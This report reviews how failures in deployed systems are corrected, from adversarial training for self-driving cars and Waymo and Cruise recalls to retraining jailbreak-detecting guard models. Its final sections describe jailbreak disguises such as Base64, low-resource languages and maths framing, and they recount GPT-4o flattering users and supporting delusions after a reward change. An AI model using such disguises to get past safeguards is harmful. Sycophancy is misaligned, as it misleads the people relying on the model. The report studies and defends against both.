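An attacker rewarded only for collisions will favour scenes in which the tested car cannot avoid one, such as when another car swerves into its side from the next lane. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on these scenes does harm because reinforcement learning works by comparing actions, and here every action ends in the same crash.

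The policy may then learn to avoid the whole situation. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction. Crossing safely earns G points, a collision costs C, and waiting earns nothing. If a share q of the crossings in training end in a collision whatever the car does, crossing is worthwhile only when

$$(1-q)\,G - q\,C > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q < \frac{G}{G+C}$$

If the penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for a crossing, the car should cross only when the chance of a collision, q, is below 1 in 11. In real traffic q might be one in a million, so the car should go. If the attacker raises q to 10 percent, the best policy is to wait forever. Longer training wouldn't change this, because waiting would be the correct response to the simulated traffic. The weights used in measuring risk would restore the true value of q, but they would also make the dangerous scenes count for almost nothing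 in training.

*From Attacks to Curricula* lists timid driving and a complete collapse of training as possible results, but it is less clear how often either happens in practice. Some evidence comes from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which compares several attackers. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent. A crude attacker with hand-written rules made a trained car crash in 70 percent of scenes, compared with 37 percent for CAT. Under attack, policies trained against the crude attacker crashed less often than policies trained only on recordings. In ordinary traffic, they crashed in 20.1 percent of scenes, compared with 20.9 percent for the policies trained on recordings, but completed slightly less of their routes. Both differences in ordinary traffic are small enough to be chance.

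Training against CAT lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic to 18.3 percent and increased the share of the route the cars completed. The objection therefore seems to hold for very aggressive attackers, while a moderate attacker that occasionally produces a hopeless scene can still do more good than harm.

### Removing the hopeless scenes

Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, removes unsolvable scenes using an expert driver, a rule-based program given the exact future path of every other vehicle. A scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85 percent of the route. For each recording, a network proposes 32 paths for the attacking vehicle, and the expert drives against each one. Further training with direct preference optimisation, a method borrowed from language models, then makes the network favour the solvable paths over the others.

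This cut the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20. The remaining scenes came as close to collision as before, with the average minimum time to collision unchanged at 0.58 seconds. But the original 606 were only about 4 percent of all the scenes CAT's generator produced.

The expert is an imperfect test of whether a crash can be avoided. It brakes, speeds up and follows its lane, but never swerves around an obstacle, so a scene in which swerving is the only escape counts as unsolvable. It also reacts to traffic that a driver couldn't see. Suppose a car hidden by a building runs a red light at full speed. The expert could brake at its own green light and let the other car pass, so the scene would count as solvable. A policy that can't see behind the building could avoid the crash only by slowing down at every green light. Engineers do want that kind of caution in the case of the child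 behind the van, because slowing down a little causes little delay and children do step out. The filter treats the two cases the same because it doesn't account for how common a hazard is or what the driver could have known.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) filters by rules instead. It keeps a scene only if the simulator can run it, the vehicles obey physics, and the other drivers obey traffic law. The last rule is meant to exclude unavoidable collisions, and the paper's example is a vehicle driving the wrong way into oncoming traffic. But the paper's tests include wrong-way drivers, and the retrained cars get through 81 to 93 percent of those scenes. A filter that discards everything illegal would therefore discard many hazards that a car can learn to handle.

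### Limiting the attacker

A gentler attacker is another way to avoid hopeless scenes. ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization*, draws the attacking vehicle's path at random, with probabilities that depend on the score J that the tested car would get:

$$P^{*}(\text{path}\mid\text{scene}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{traffic}}(\text{path}\mid\text{scene})\; e^{-J/\tau}$$

The first factor keeps the path close to real traffic, and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the attacker favors harmful paths. If two equally plausible paths would leave the car with scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the attacker picks the more harmful one about 7 times as often at a temperature of 0.1. At a temperature of 5, it picks them almost equally often, and near zero it always picks the more harmful one. A temperature of 0.1 worked best in the experiments. Near zero, the attacks were apparently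 too hard for the policy early in training.

The score J covers progress and comfort as well as collisions, so the attacker also gains when the car stalls at a junction or leaves the road. This should discourage overly cautious driving, because the attacker can easily lower the score of a car that stops whenever another vehicle comes close. As the policy improves, ADV-0 also retrains the attacker on pairs of paths, favouring the path that would now lower the policy's score more.

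Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, limit how often the attacker can act. Their attacker alters the tested car's readings of other vehicles' positions and speeds, as a faulty or hacked sensor might, rather than controlling the traffic. A left turn across traffic lasts up to 30 time steps, and the attacker may interfere in only five of them, so it has to learn which moments matter. The attacker's score depends only on collisions, while the car's also depends on speed.

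Such sparse attacks produce little training data. Wei and colleagues' method, CARRL, therefore stores attacked moments in a separate memory and draws half of every training batch from it, much as Lipton and colleagues did with dangerous moments. CARRL also penalises the car for acting very differently on an altered observation than on the true one.

When the attacker could shift each number only slightly, CARRL collided in 3.7 percent of turns. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, collided in 82 percent, and the best of the other methods collided in 32 percent. But CARRL's collision rate rose to 39 percent when the attack was a little over twice as strong.

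### What ordinary driving costs

CARRL shows most clearly how caution can slow a car down. With no attacker present, both CARRL and PPO completed every turn without a collision, but CARRL averaged 10.98 metres per second and PPO 12.97, so CARRL was 15 percent slower without preventing any collisions. Wei and colleagues consider this a justified trade-off, and it may be for a car with unreliable sensors. On a busy street, turning left 15 percent more slowly might create other risks, which a test at one simulated junction can't show.

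AlignADV had no such cost in its tests. Mei and colleagues trained on 382 nine-second scenes from Waymo recordings and tested on 98 others.

| Training | Crashes in ordinary traffic | Crashes under attack | Route completed in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

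Every form of adversarial training made ordinary driving safer and increased route completion. Removing the hopeless scenes lowered ordinary crashes by only about 1 percentage point compared with CAT, which is within the variation between training runs. But it sped up training, with the policy reaching a crash rate below 16 percent after about 690,000 steps instead of 950,000.

The larger improvement in the last row came from choosing scenes that suited the policy's current ability. At regular intervals, the program records what the policy would do in 149 standard situations and uses these actions, along with other data, to predict the policy's chance of success in each scene. It then picks scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure. This is also a kind of upweighting, but the weight falls as the policy learns to handle a scene. If a company added one real incident to such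 a collection, the incident would come up often at first and then less and less, without anyone setting its weight by hand. It would stay in the collection, so its weight could rise again if the policy got worse at handling it. But a scene that the policy can never learn to survive would keep the highest weight, so this kind of sampling needs the filter more than random sampling does.

ADV-0 also improved driving in ordinary traffic. Compared with training on recordings alone, it lowered the crash rate from 20.9 to 15.9 percent and raised the completed share of the route from 69 to 74 percent. With two existing driving networks that plan a path several seconds ahead, ADV-0 cut crashes by about a quarter, but the paper reports some loss of efficiency.

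These gains are easier to get when a policy starts out driving badly. Even the best policy in the table crashed in about one in eight ordinary scenes, and almost any additional practice might help a policy that poor. A policy that already drives well learns less about basic driving from an attack, so the harm from excess caution could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Starting from an explanation

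SPHINX comes closest to the situation of a company with one incident, because it starts with a failure and tries to identify the cause. Do and colleagues argue that a collision alone is a poor guide for a search. The attacker can get the same score for two crashes even if the car detected the hazard too late in one and steered indecisively in the other, and these faults call for different training.

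The program therefore measures which parts of the camera image most influenced the driving network during the failure, how uncertain the network was about steering and braking, and how abruptly its commands changed. A model that processes images and text examines the moments around the failure and writes a diagnosis. A language model then designs new scenes that should provoke the same fault, and the driving network trains on those that pass the filter, together with its original data.

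Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two methods that also use language models but do not look inside the driving network. Averaged over four driving networks, the cars got through 30 percent of the dangerous scenes before retraining, 50 and 65 percent after retraining with the two other methods, and 90 percent after retraining with SPHINX. If the difference comes from the diagnosis, this strongly supports working out the cause before generating variants. But the comparison doesn't test SPHINX with a deliberately wrong diagnosis, which would be the most direct check. It also covers only dangerous scenes, so a network that had learned to brake for everything might do well on it.

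There is limited but encouraging evidence that the program correctly identifies what influenced the network. In a sequence of 13 images, hiding the parts it picked out changed the steering, while hiding random patches hardly affected it.

The van scene would be hard for this approach. The important part of the image is a gap where nothing is visible yet, and the network may have ignored it. A map of what influenced the network can't directly show what should have influenced it. The most uncertain and abrupt moments would also come after the child appeared, so the diagnosis would probably be that the car braked half a second late. Scenes built from that diagnosis would train faster braking, but the more useful lesson is to approach more slowly. An engineer who understood the incident could correct the diagnosis before the search began.

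### Facing a different attacker

Fixing one weakness may create another. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this the seesaw problem. University of Michigan Engineering quotes him as saying that after engineers train a system on variations of one failure, another side of the same problem or a completely new one appears. Similarly, a policy trained against one attacker might adapt to that attacker's behavior without becoming safer against anything else.

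*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* has the best test of this. It trained policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, then tested each attacker on policies that had trained against the other attackers. None of the policies had trained against SAGE, another method for generating attacks (unrelated to SAGE-RL). The table shows average crash rates.

| Trained on | Ordinary traffic | Hand-written attacker | CAT | SAGE | ADV-0 |
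|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Hand-written attacker | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

ADV-0's gains carry over well to other attackers. Compared with training on recordings, it cut crashes by 23 percent against its own attacks and by 22 to 30 percent against the others. According to the paper, policies trained by the older methods do worse against unfamiliar attacks, but these averages show little sign of this. For example, policies trained against CAT did no better against CAT than policies trained against the hand-written rules.

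However, all these attackers make other road users behave dangerously in the same simulator, so the result shows transfer between search methods but not between kinds of danger. For example, a policy could improve in every column of the table and still drive past the van too fast.

CARRL's results are more mixed. Wei and colleagues trained a second version against an attacker that could interfere at every step, then tested both versions against that attacker. CARRL, which had trained only on sparse attacks, had 27 percent fewer collisions than the second version but completed somewhat fewer turns. Every turn ends in success, in a collision or with the car still waiting when time runs out, so CARRL must have left more turns unfinished.

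SPHINX provides little evidence on this point because part of its test set came from the same generator as its training scenes. Do and colleagues built the test set by pooling the dangerous scenes that SPHINX and two competing methods had generated.

### From the simulator to the road

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* also tests policies on rare scenes from real recordings, chosen because vehicles came very close, braked hard or moved unusually. When traffic reacted to the car, policies trained only on ordinary recordings had a near miss in 90 percent of these scenes, compared with 83 percent after training with CAT, 74 percent with the hand-written attacker and 63 percent with ADV-0. Near misses exclude collisions, so the rate could also fall because more encounters ended in crashes. That is unlikely for ADV-0, because the average minimum time to collision rose from 0.59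 to 0.99 seconds. The car's sensors and the other drivers' reactions are still simulated.

The paper also proves a lower limit on how well a policy will do in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{attacked}} - \frac{\gamma\,\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[D_{\text{KL}}\right]}$$

Here J is the policy's expected score, V_max is the highest value the policy could expect from any situation, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. D_KL measures how far the attacker has moved from the original model of traffic. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, the fraction is 140. Even if D_KL is only 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times V_max, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the original model, and a new kind of incident would break that assumption.

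All four 2026 methods have reported results only from simulation, and Wei and colleagues tested theirs at just one junction. The Michigan group used real vehicles, but on closed tracks. The 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold speed-ups from 2023 are for measuring crash rates, and the 90 percent improvement from 2026 comes from a site where the university chooses what the car will meet. American drivers crash about once in 530,000 miles, according to Feng and colleagues, so showing an improvement on that rate on public roads would take millions of miles of driving with the retrained policy.

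## What happened when robotaxi failures were corrected

Robotaxi companies have also had to correct failures on public roads. US law requires them to report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Their filings include exact dates but few technical details. The longest record is about how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses.

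American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a sign that folds out from the side, is extended. A stopped bus can hide a child, just as the parked van does, so the law requires drivers to wait even when they can't see a child.

### How the failure began

Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that these features caused the problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. A car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, could then treat itself as being in the way and drive on.

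The failure was therefore a side effect of another change. The features for priority vehicles already existed, but the predictions they relied on had changed. The 100 million miles that Waymo's system had driven by July 2025 all came before this release, so they could not show the problem.

On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same date, but the two documents don't make clear whether it was the same event. The Atlanta car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

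That month, Waymo's engineers investigated an increase in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November, without waiting for the next regular release. The fix makes the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. The same release included other school bus improvements, which the filing does not describe.

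Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already updated them, so none had to go back to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

### After the fix

Austin's school district wrote to Waymo on 20 November about 19 violations that school year. According to the letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours its buses were running, and Waymo refused.

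Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have had it yet. A missing fix is less likely to explain later violations, such as the one on 1 December reported in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that two or three more violations followed and that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

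*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the best-documented violation, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a message asking a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it.

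Another violation followed two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports one more on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, since most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

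### Different causes with the same result

Several faults can make a car pass a stopped school bus. In the cases Waymo traced for its recall, the car responded to the bus but then prioritized the wrong thing. Waymo said its car in Atlanta had been unable to see the stop sign or the flashing lights, and that the company had since corrected this scenario, according to *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*. On 12 January, the car stopped and waited, but a person gave it the wrong answer, so the November fix could have worked perfectly without preventing the violation.

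There may be other causes. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving vehicles for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation does not match the videos, because in many of them the car never visibly stops or even slows down. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin district, also told School Transportation News that some of the cars did not stop. Waymo's recall covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping".

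Waymo defined the defect by its cause, and NHTSA by its result. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, covered every case in which a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason. The fix was incomplete by NHTSA's definition. It may have succeeded by Waymo's, but nobody has published the causes of enough later incidents to tell. Starting from the result also led NHTSA to ask, almost six weeks before the Michigan worker's mistake, what part remote workers play in deciding whether a car may pass a bus.

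This is a problem for any method that starts from one incident. Engineers could have simulated variations of the September failure with other buses, other streets and worse light, but each would have tested whether the car leaves too soon to make way. None would have included a remote worker misreading a picture, unless someone had already thought of that as a way the car might end up passing a bus. Preventing the January violation would have taken a different change, such as having the car ignore the worker's "No" when its own cameras show flashing lights, or giving the worker a clearer view.

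### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing refers to "software changes", a "software hotfix" and a "software update", but never mentions retraining. A programmer could have made the car prioritize staying stopped over making way by writing a rule, changing a penalty in the software that plans the car's path, or training a network on new examples. The faulty predictions probably came from a trained network, but Waymo has not explained what it changed about them in August.

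Koopman suspects a major switch to end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor readings into driving. He expects such systems to do well in ordinary traffic but to be hard to correct in rare cases. He presents the link to the school-bus failures as speculation. The filing offers little support for it, because it describes one feature that yields to priority vehicles and another method that predicts what they will do, which sounds more like a system with several parts.

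The parking lot tests are the closest thing to public evidence about training. In a statement that Koopman quotes, Waymo called them a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Koopman takes this to mean additional training data, but Waymo may have wanted the recordings for testing. Recordings of seven makes of bus would help a network that had trouble recognising the lights. They would help less if the fault was in how the car set its priorities, and a single parking lot leaves out most of what happens on a street. The later violations do not show that the data was useless, because it is unclear when any of it affected the cars on the road.

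The case is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to correct a deployed driving system. But it can't show that fine-tuning on an incident fails, because nobody outside Waymo knows whether Waymo did that.

### Counting the violations

The published counts cover different things.

| Who counted | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, December 2025 | 12 | Citations it linked to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November |
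| Austin's school district, 20 November 2025 | 19 | All violations on record that school year |
| Austin's school district, 20 November 2025 | 5 | The part of those 19 that came after Waymo's letter of 5 November |
| Austin's school district, mid-January 2026 | 24 | All violations on record that school year |
| Atlanta's public schools | 6 | All violations on record |

Some news reports have confused the total number of violations with the number after the update. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 Austin violations after the update. That can't be right, because the district sent its letter only three days after Waymo finished installing the update. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, also gives 19 as the total in the letter.

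The violation counts suggest that the fix helped but don't establish it. The district put the earlier rate at 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. It then counted five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. If about six of those were school weeks, the old rate would have produced nine violations, and there would have been about a 12 percent chance of seeing five or fewer. The number of Waymo cars on Austin's streets may also have changed.

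NHTSA's "majority" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The August release was broadly deployed about nine weeks before the fix was fully installed, and the query opened about fifty weeks after that. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 80 percent of them would have come after the fix, leaving out some fourteen weeks of school holidays. A majority of 55 percent would therefore mean that the rate had dropped considerably, while a majority of 95 percent would mean that it had risen. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency has kept the total confidential. In Austin's public counts alone, most of the violations came before the fix, so NHTSA is presumably counting many that the public has not heard about.

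Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. If that is correct, Austin has had roughly 20 school weeks without one, and by the 3/n rule the current rate is probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate the district reported a year earlier. That would be a real success, but the claim is Waymo's own, and a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, while the reports from Atlanta depend on bystanders, as Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes. Even if the failures have stopped, it is unclear from the public record which change stopped them. Waymo may have altered the software again, retrained a network or given its remote workers better instructions.

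Case reports like these also leave out the violations that a fix prevented. If a car stays stopped in December where it would have driven on in October, there is no letter, citation or video, so a partly successful fix can look like a complete failure.

### Better or worse than human drivers

Waymo has defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its November update had made the cars better than people around school buses. In January it told Reuters that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers" (Carrier Management, 2026). It has not published the figures behind this claim. It also says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving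 pedestrians, but that figure is an average over all driving.

Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion, using a rough calculation to estimate that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse. Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had issued over 7,000 citations in an area with around 700,000 residents, which Koopman treats as a rate of about 1 percent.

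That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives all day. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week. With 2,000 to 3,000 cars, that is between 650 and 1,000 miles per car, while an average private car in the United States covers a little over 200. Per mile, the gap would shrink to a factor of 2 to 3.5. The right comparison would be violations per stopped school bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped buses its cars have encountered.

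Koopman also cites a police figure that about 98 percent of drivers who got a citation in the first semester did not get a second, and concludes that people are easier to train than a Waymo. The figure doesn't support this, because if only about 1 driver in 100 gets a citation, nearly everyone who gets one would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing. The fall in Austin's annual violations after it installed the cameras, from at least 10,000 to a little over 7,000, is better evidence that drivers respond.

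His main argument, which doesn't depend on any of these numbers, is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation, and that good average performance doesn't excuse a clear, repeated violation. He wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside the conditions its system was built for, and to avoid them until it could show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo could have done this without retraining anything, because Austin publishes its bus stops and times.

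### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo did restrict its service after a different failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company limited freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

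Like the school bus failures, the construction zone failures had more than one cause. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* quotes the recall notice, in which Waymo wrote that its cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard. The second fault resembles the one from the previous autumn, when the cars prioritised making way for a bus over waiting for it. It is not known whether the two faults have a common origin in Waymo's software.

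The first restriction covered only Phoenix, where the failure had appeared, and within a month the failure appeared in another city. Suspending freeway driving everywhere prevents the failure whatever its cause, including causes that nobody has found, but the cars then can't use freeways at all. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles while the permanent fix was still in development.

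These 13 events may give engineers only a few different construction zones to train on. The events happened on only three days, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place.

### One pedestrian, one recall

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to respond to a single event in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the next lane, where a Cruise car could not stop in time. According to Autoblog (2023), the car then pulled over to the side of the road, as it was programmed to do, and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

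Cruise's recall covered 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that, after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground, the collision detection system could make it pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions. A car that never moved after contact would not have dragged the pedestrian, but it would block the road after every minor collision. A good fix has to distinguish collisions after which the car should pull over from those after which it should stay put, and Cruise had one real example of the second kind.

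Cruise had filed another recall earlier that year, after one of its cars misjudged how an articulated vehicle would move and collided with it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, the company stated that the scenario "would not recur" after a software update. That may well be true, but the claim covers only that scenario, and studying the collision would not have led engineers to anticipate a person trapped under a car.

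Checking the October fix on the road would have been nearly impossible. Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision could have happened once in 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence before anyone could be confident that the rate had fallen. Waymo's fleet, at its late-2025 pace, would have needed between 15 weeks and almost three years to drive that far. Cruise had already taken its driverless cars off the road on 26 October, so any evidence for the fix before they returned had to come from simulation or staged tests.

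## Language-model products corrected after failures in use

Waymo and Cruise published very little about the training behind their fixes. Some developers of language-model products have published more, including how many examples they used and how the fix affected the rest of the model.

### Updating a guard model

The most detailed account concerns a guard model that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese cybersecurity company, sells to businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company has corrected it since April 2026:

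1. Staff confirm a failure, describe where harmful requests of this kind end and harmless ones begin, and attach at least 30 examples. Some failures come from customers or from the company's own attack exercises. A program also looks for groups of requests unlike the training data, but it alerts staff only when a group has 30 members.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful. For a new kind of jailbreak, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to plain requests from a large pool. For a new harmful subject, they imitate the examples, and every harmless example is a look-alike, such as a request for arguments against gambling.
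3. Another program checks the labels and sends faulty examples back.
4. The guard model now in use classifies every example eight times. The program keeps all the hard examples, meaning those it ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones.
5. Sangfor trains a new model on everything it has kept from this round and all earlier ones. It releases the model if it scores at least 95 on the new failure and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

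The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones.

Step 4 weights the training set towards the model's own errors. The program adds one easy example for every four hard ones in whichever class, harmful or harmless, the model handles worse, and one for every two in the other class. When the failure was helping people gamble, there were 2,080 hard examples. The published totals imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 harmless, so the final set had about 1,900 harmful and 840 harmless examples. The table compares this mix with the alternatives.

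| Training examples on gambling | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% | 52.4 |
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones at the higher rate on the worse side | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Hard ones, plus easy ones at the higher rate on the better side (the chosen mix) | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |

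Training only on the original model's mistakes produced the worst of the four new models, so a company that collects only failures leaves out useful data. The chosen mix did slightly better than the full set in this test and no better in a second, so its main advantage is that it needs about a third less data. In the second test, the original model had the opposite fault, flagging 66.9 percent of harmless role-play requests as well as 97.4 percent of harmful ones. Retraining cut the share of harmless requests flagged to 1.7 percent.

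In two months, the process fixed 14 of 15 new failures without engineers. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and the company's staff took over after two failed attempts. Each of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe in detail took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the company's manual method took 40 to 90 hours.

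The guard model lost very little of what it had learned before. After the sixth round, its score on each of the five earlier failures was within 0.6 points of what it had been right after that failure's round. On six public safety tests, the final model scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original. One of these scores fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the gambling round but mostly recovered later.

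Training on one kind of failure helped with other versions of that failure but did little for other kinds. The final model scored between 92 and 97 on versions of the three jailbreaks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from other researchers' attacks. But five rounds of training on other failures raised the score on harmful requests disguised as mathematics only from 58.0 to 68.7. The sixth round, which targeted this disguise, raised it to 97.0.

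The process also needs at least 30 examples. With a jailbreak, staff can probably produce the other 29 by using the trick themselves. With a new harmful subject, they may have to wait for customers to encounter it again. At the van's rate of once in five million miles, collecting 30 examples would take 150 million miles. The experiments varied the mix of training data but not the number of starting examples, so it is unclear whether five would have been enough. The earlier Rapid Response experiments succeeded with one example, but only for jailbreaks.

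Sangfor staff co-wrote the paper, and a failure counts as closed when the new model passes the company's own test. The test sets come mostly from real traffic, and the company has released the sets for the six failures. It has not reported how often customers still encounter a failure after a fix, which would be better evidence.

### Whether new updates erase old ones

Sangfor protects earlier fixes by starting each training round from the same base model and training on all the accumulated data. Repeatedly updating one model would take less compute, but each update could overwrite the previous one.

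Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the less demanding approach in *AdaptiveGuard*, using a small guard model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The system measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from those of ordinary prompts. If the distance is large, it trains on that prompt, changing only a small set of added parameters.

The researchers tried ten types of jailbreak, training the model on one prompt at a time. For a typical jailbreak, the model reached its best detection rate after two prompts. That is close to learning from a single event, but some of these jailbreaks wrap every request in the same long template, which makes the next one easy to recognise. The model took longer to learn to detect prompts in Zulu and in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits.

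F1 on ordinary prompts stayed near 85 throughout. Updating all the parameters instead lowered it to 80, so restricting the update helped preserve the model's existing abilities.

In those tests, the model started afresh for each type of jailbreak. Yang and colleagues then trained a single model on all ten types in turn, and it caught every test prompt. They conclude that the model remembers earlier attacks, but they describe testing each type only immediately after the updates for that type. They would have had to test the first type again at the end to find out whether later updates had erased what the model learned from it.

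The detection rate also doesn't measure a likely side effect, which is that the model blocks harmless prompts. All the unusual prompts in the test were harmful, so a model that had learned to block everything in Base64 would get a perfect score. Sangfor's harmless look-alikes guard against such overblocking.

Ming and colleagues found another weakness when they ran AdaptiveGuard on their six failures. It never reacted to two of the new harmful subjects, false claims about territory and dangerous misinformation about physical safety, because it learns only from requests that look unusual, and these look like ordinary text. On the territorial claims it scored 18.8, compared with 99.1 for Sangfor's final model.

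### Withdrawing a flattering chatbot

A guard model makes one kind of decision, so engineers can count its errors. A fault in a general-purpose chatbot may affect the tone of every answer, and it can be hard to say which are wrong.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Late on 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce this behavior, which researchers call sycophancy, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

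OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked good separately but were combined in one update. One change added a reinforcement-learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. As in Waymo's school-bus case, the failure was a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

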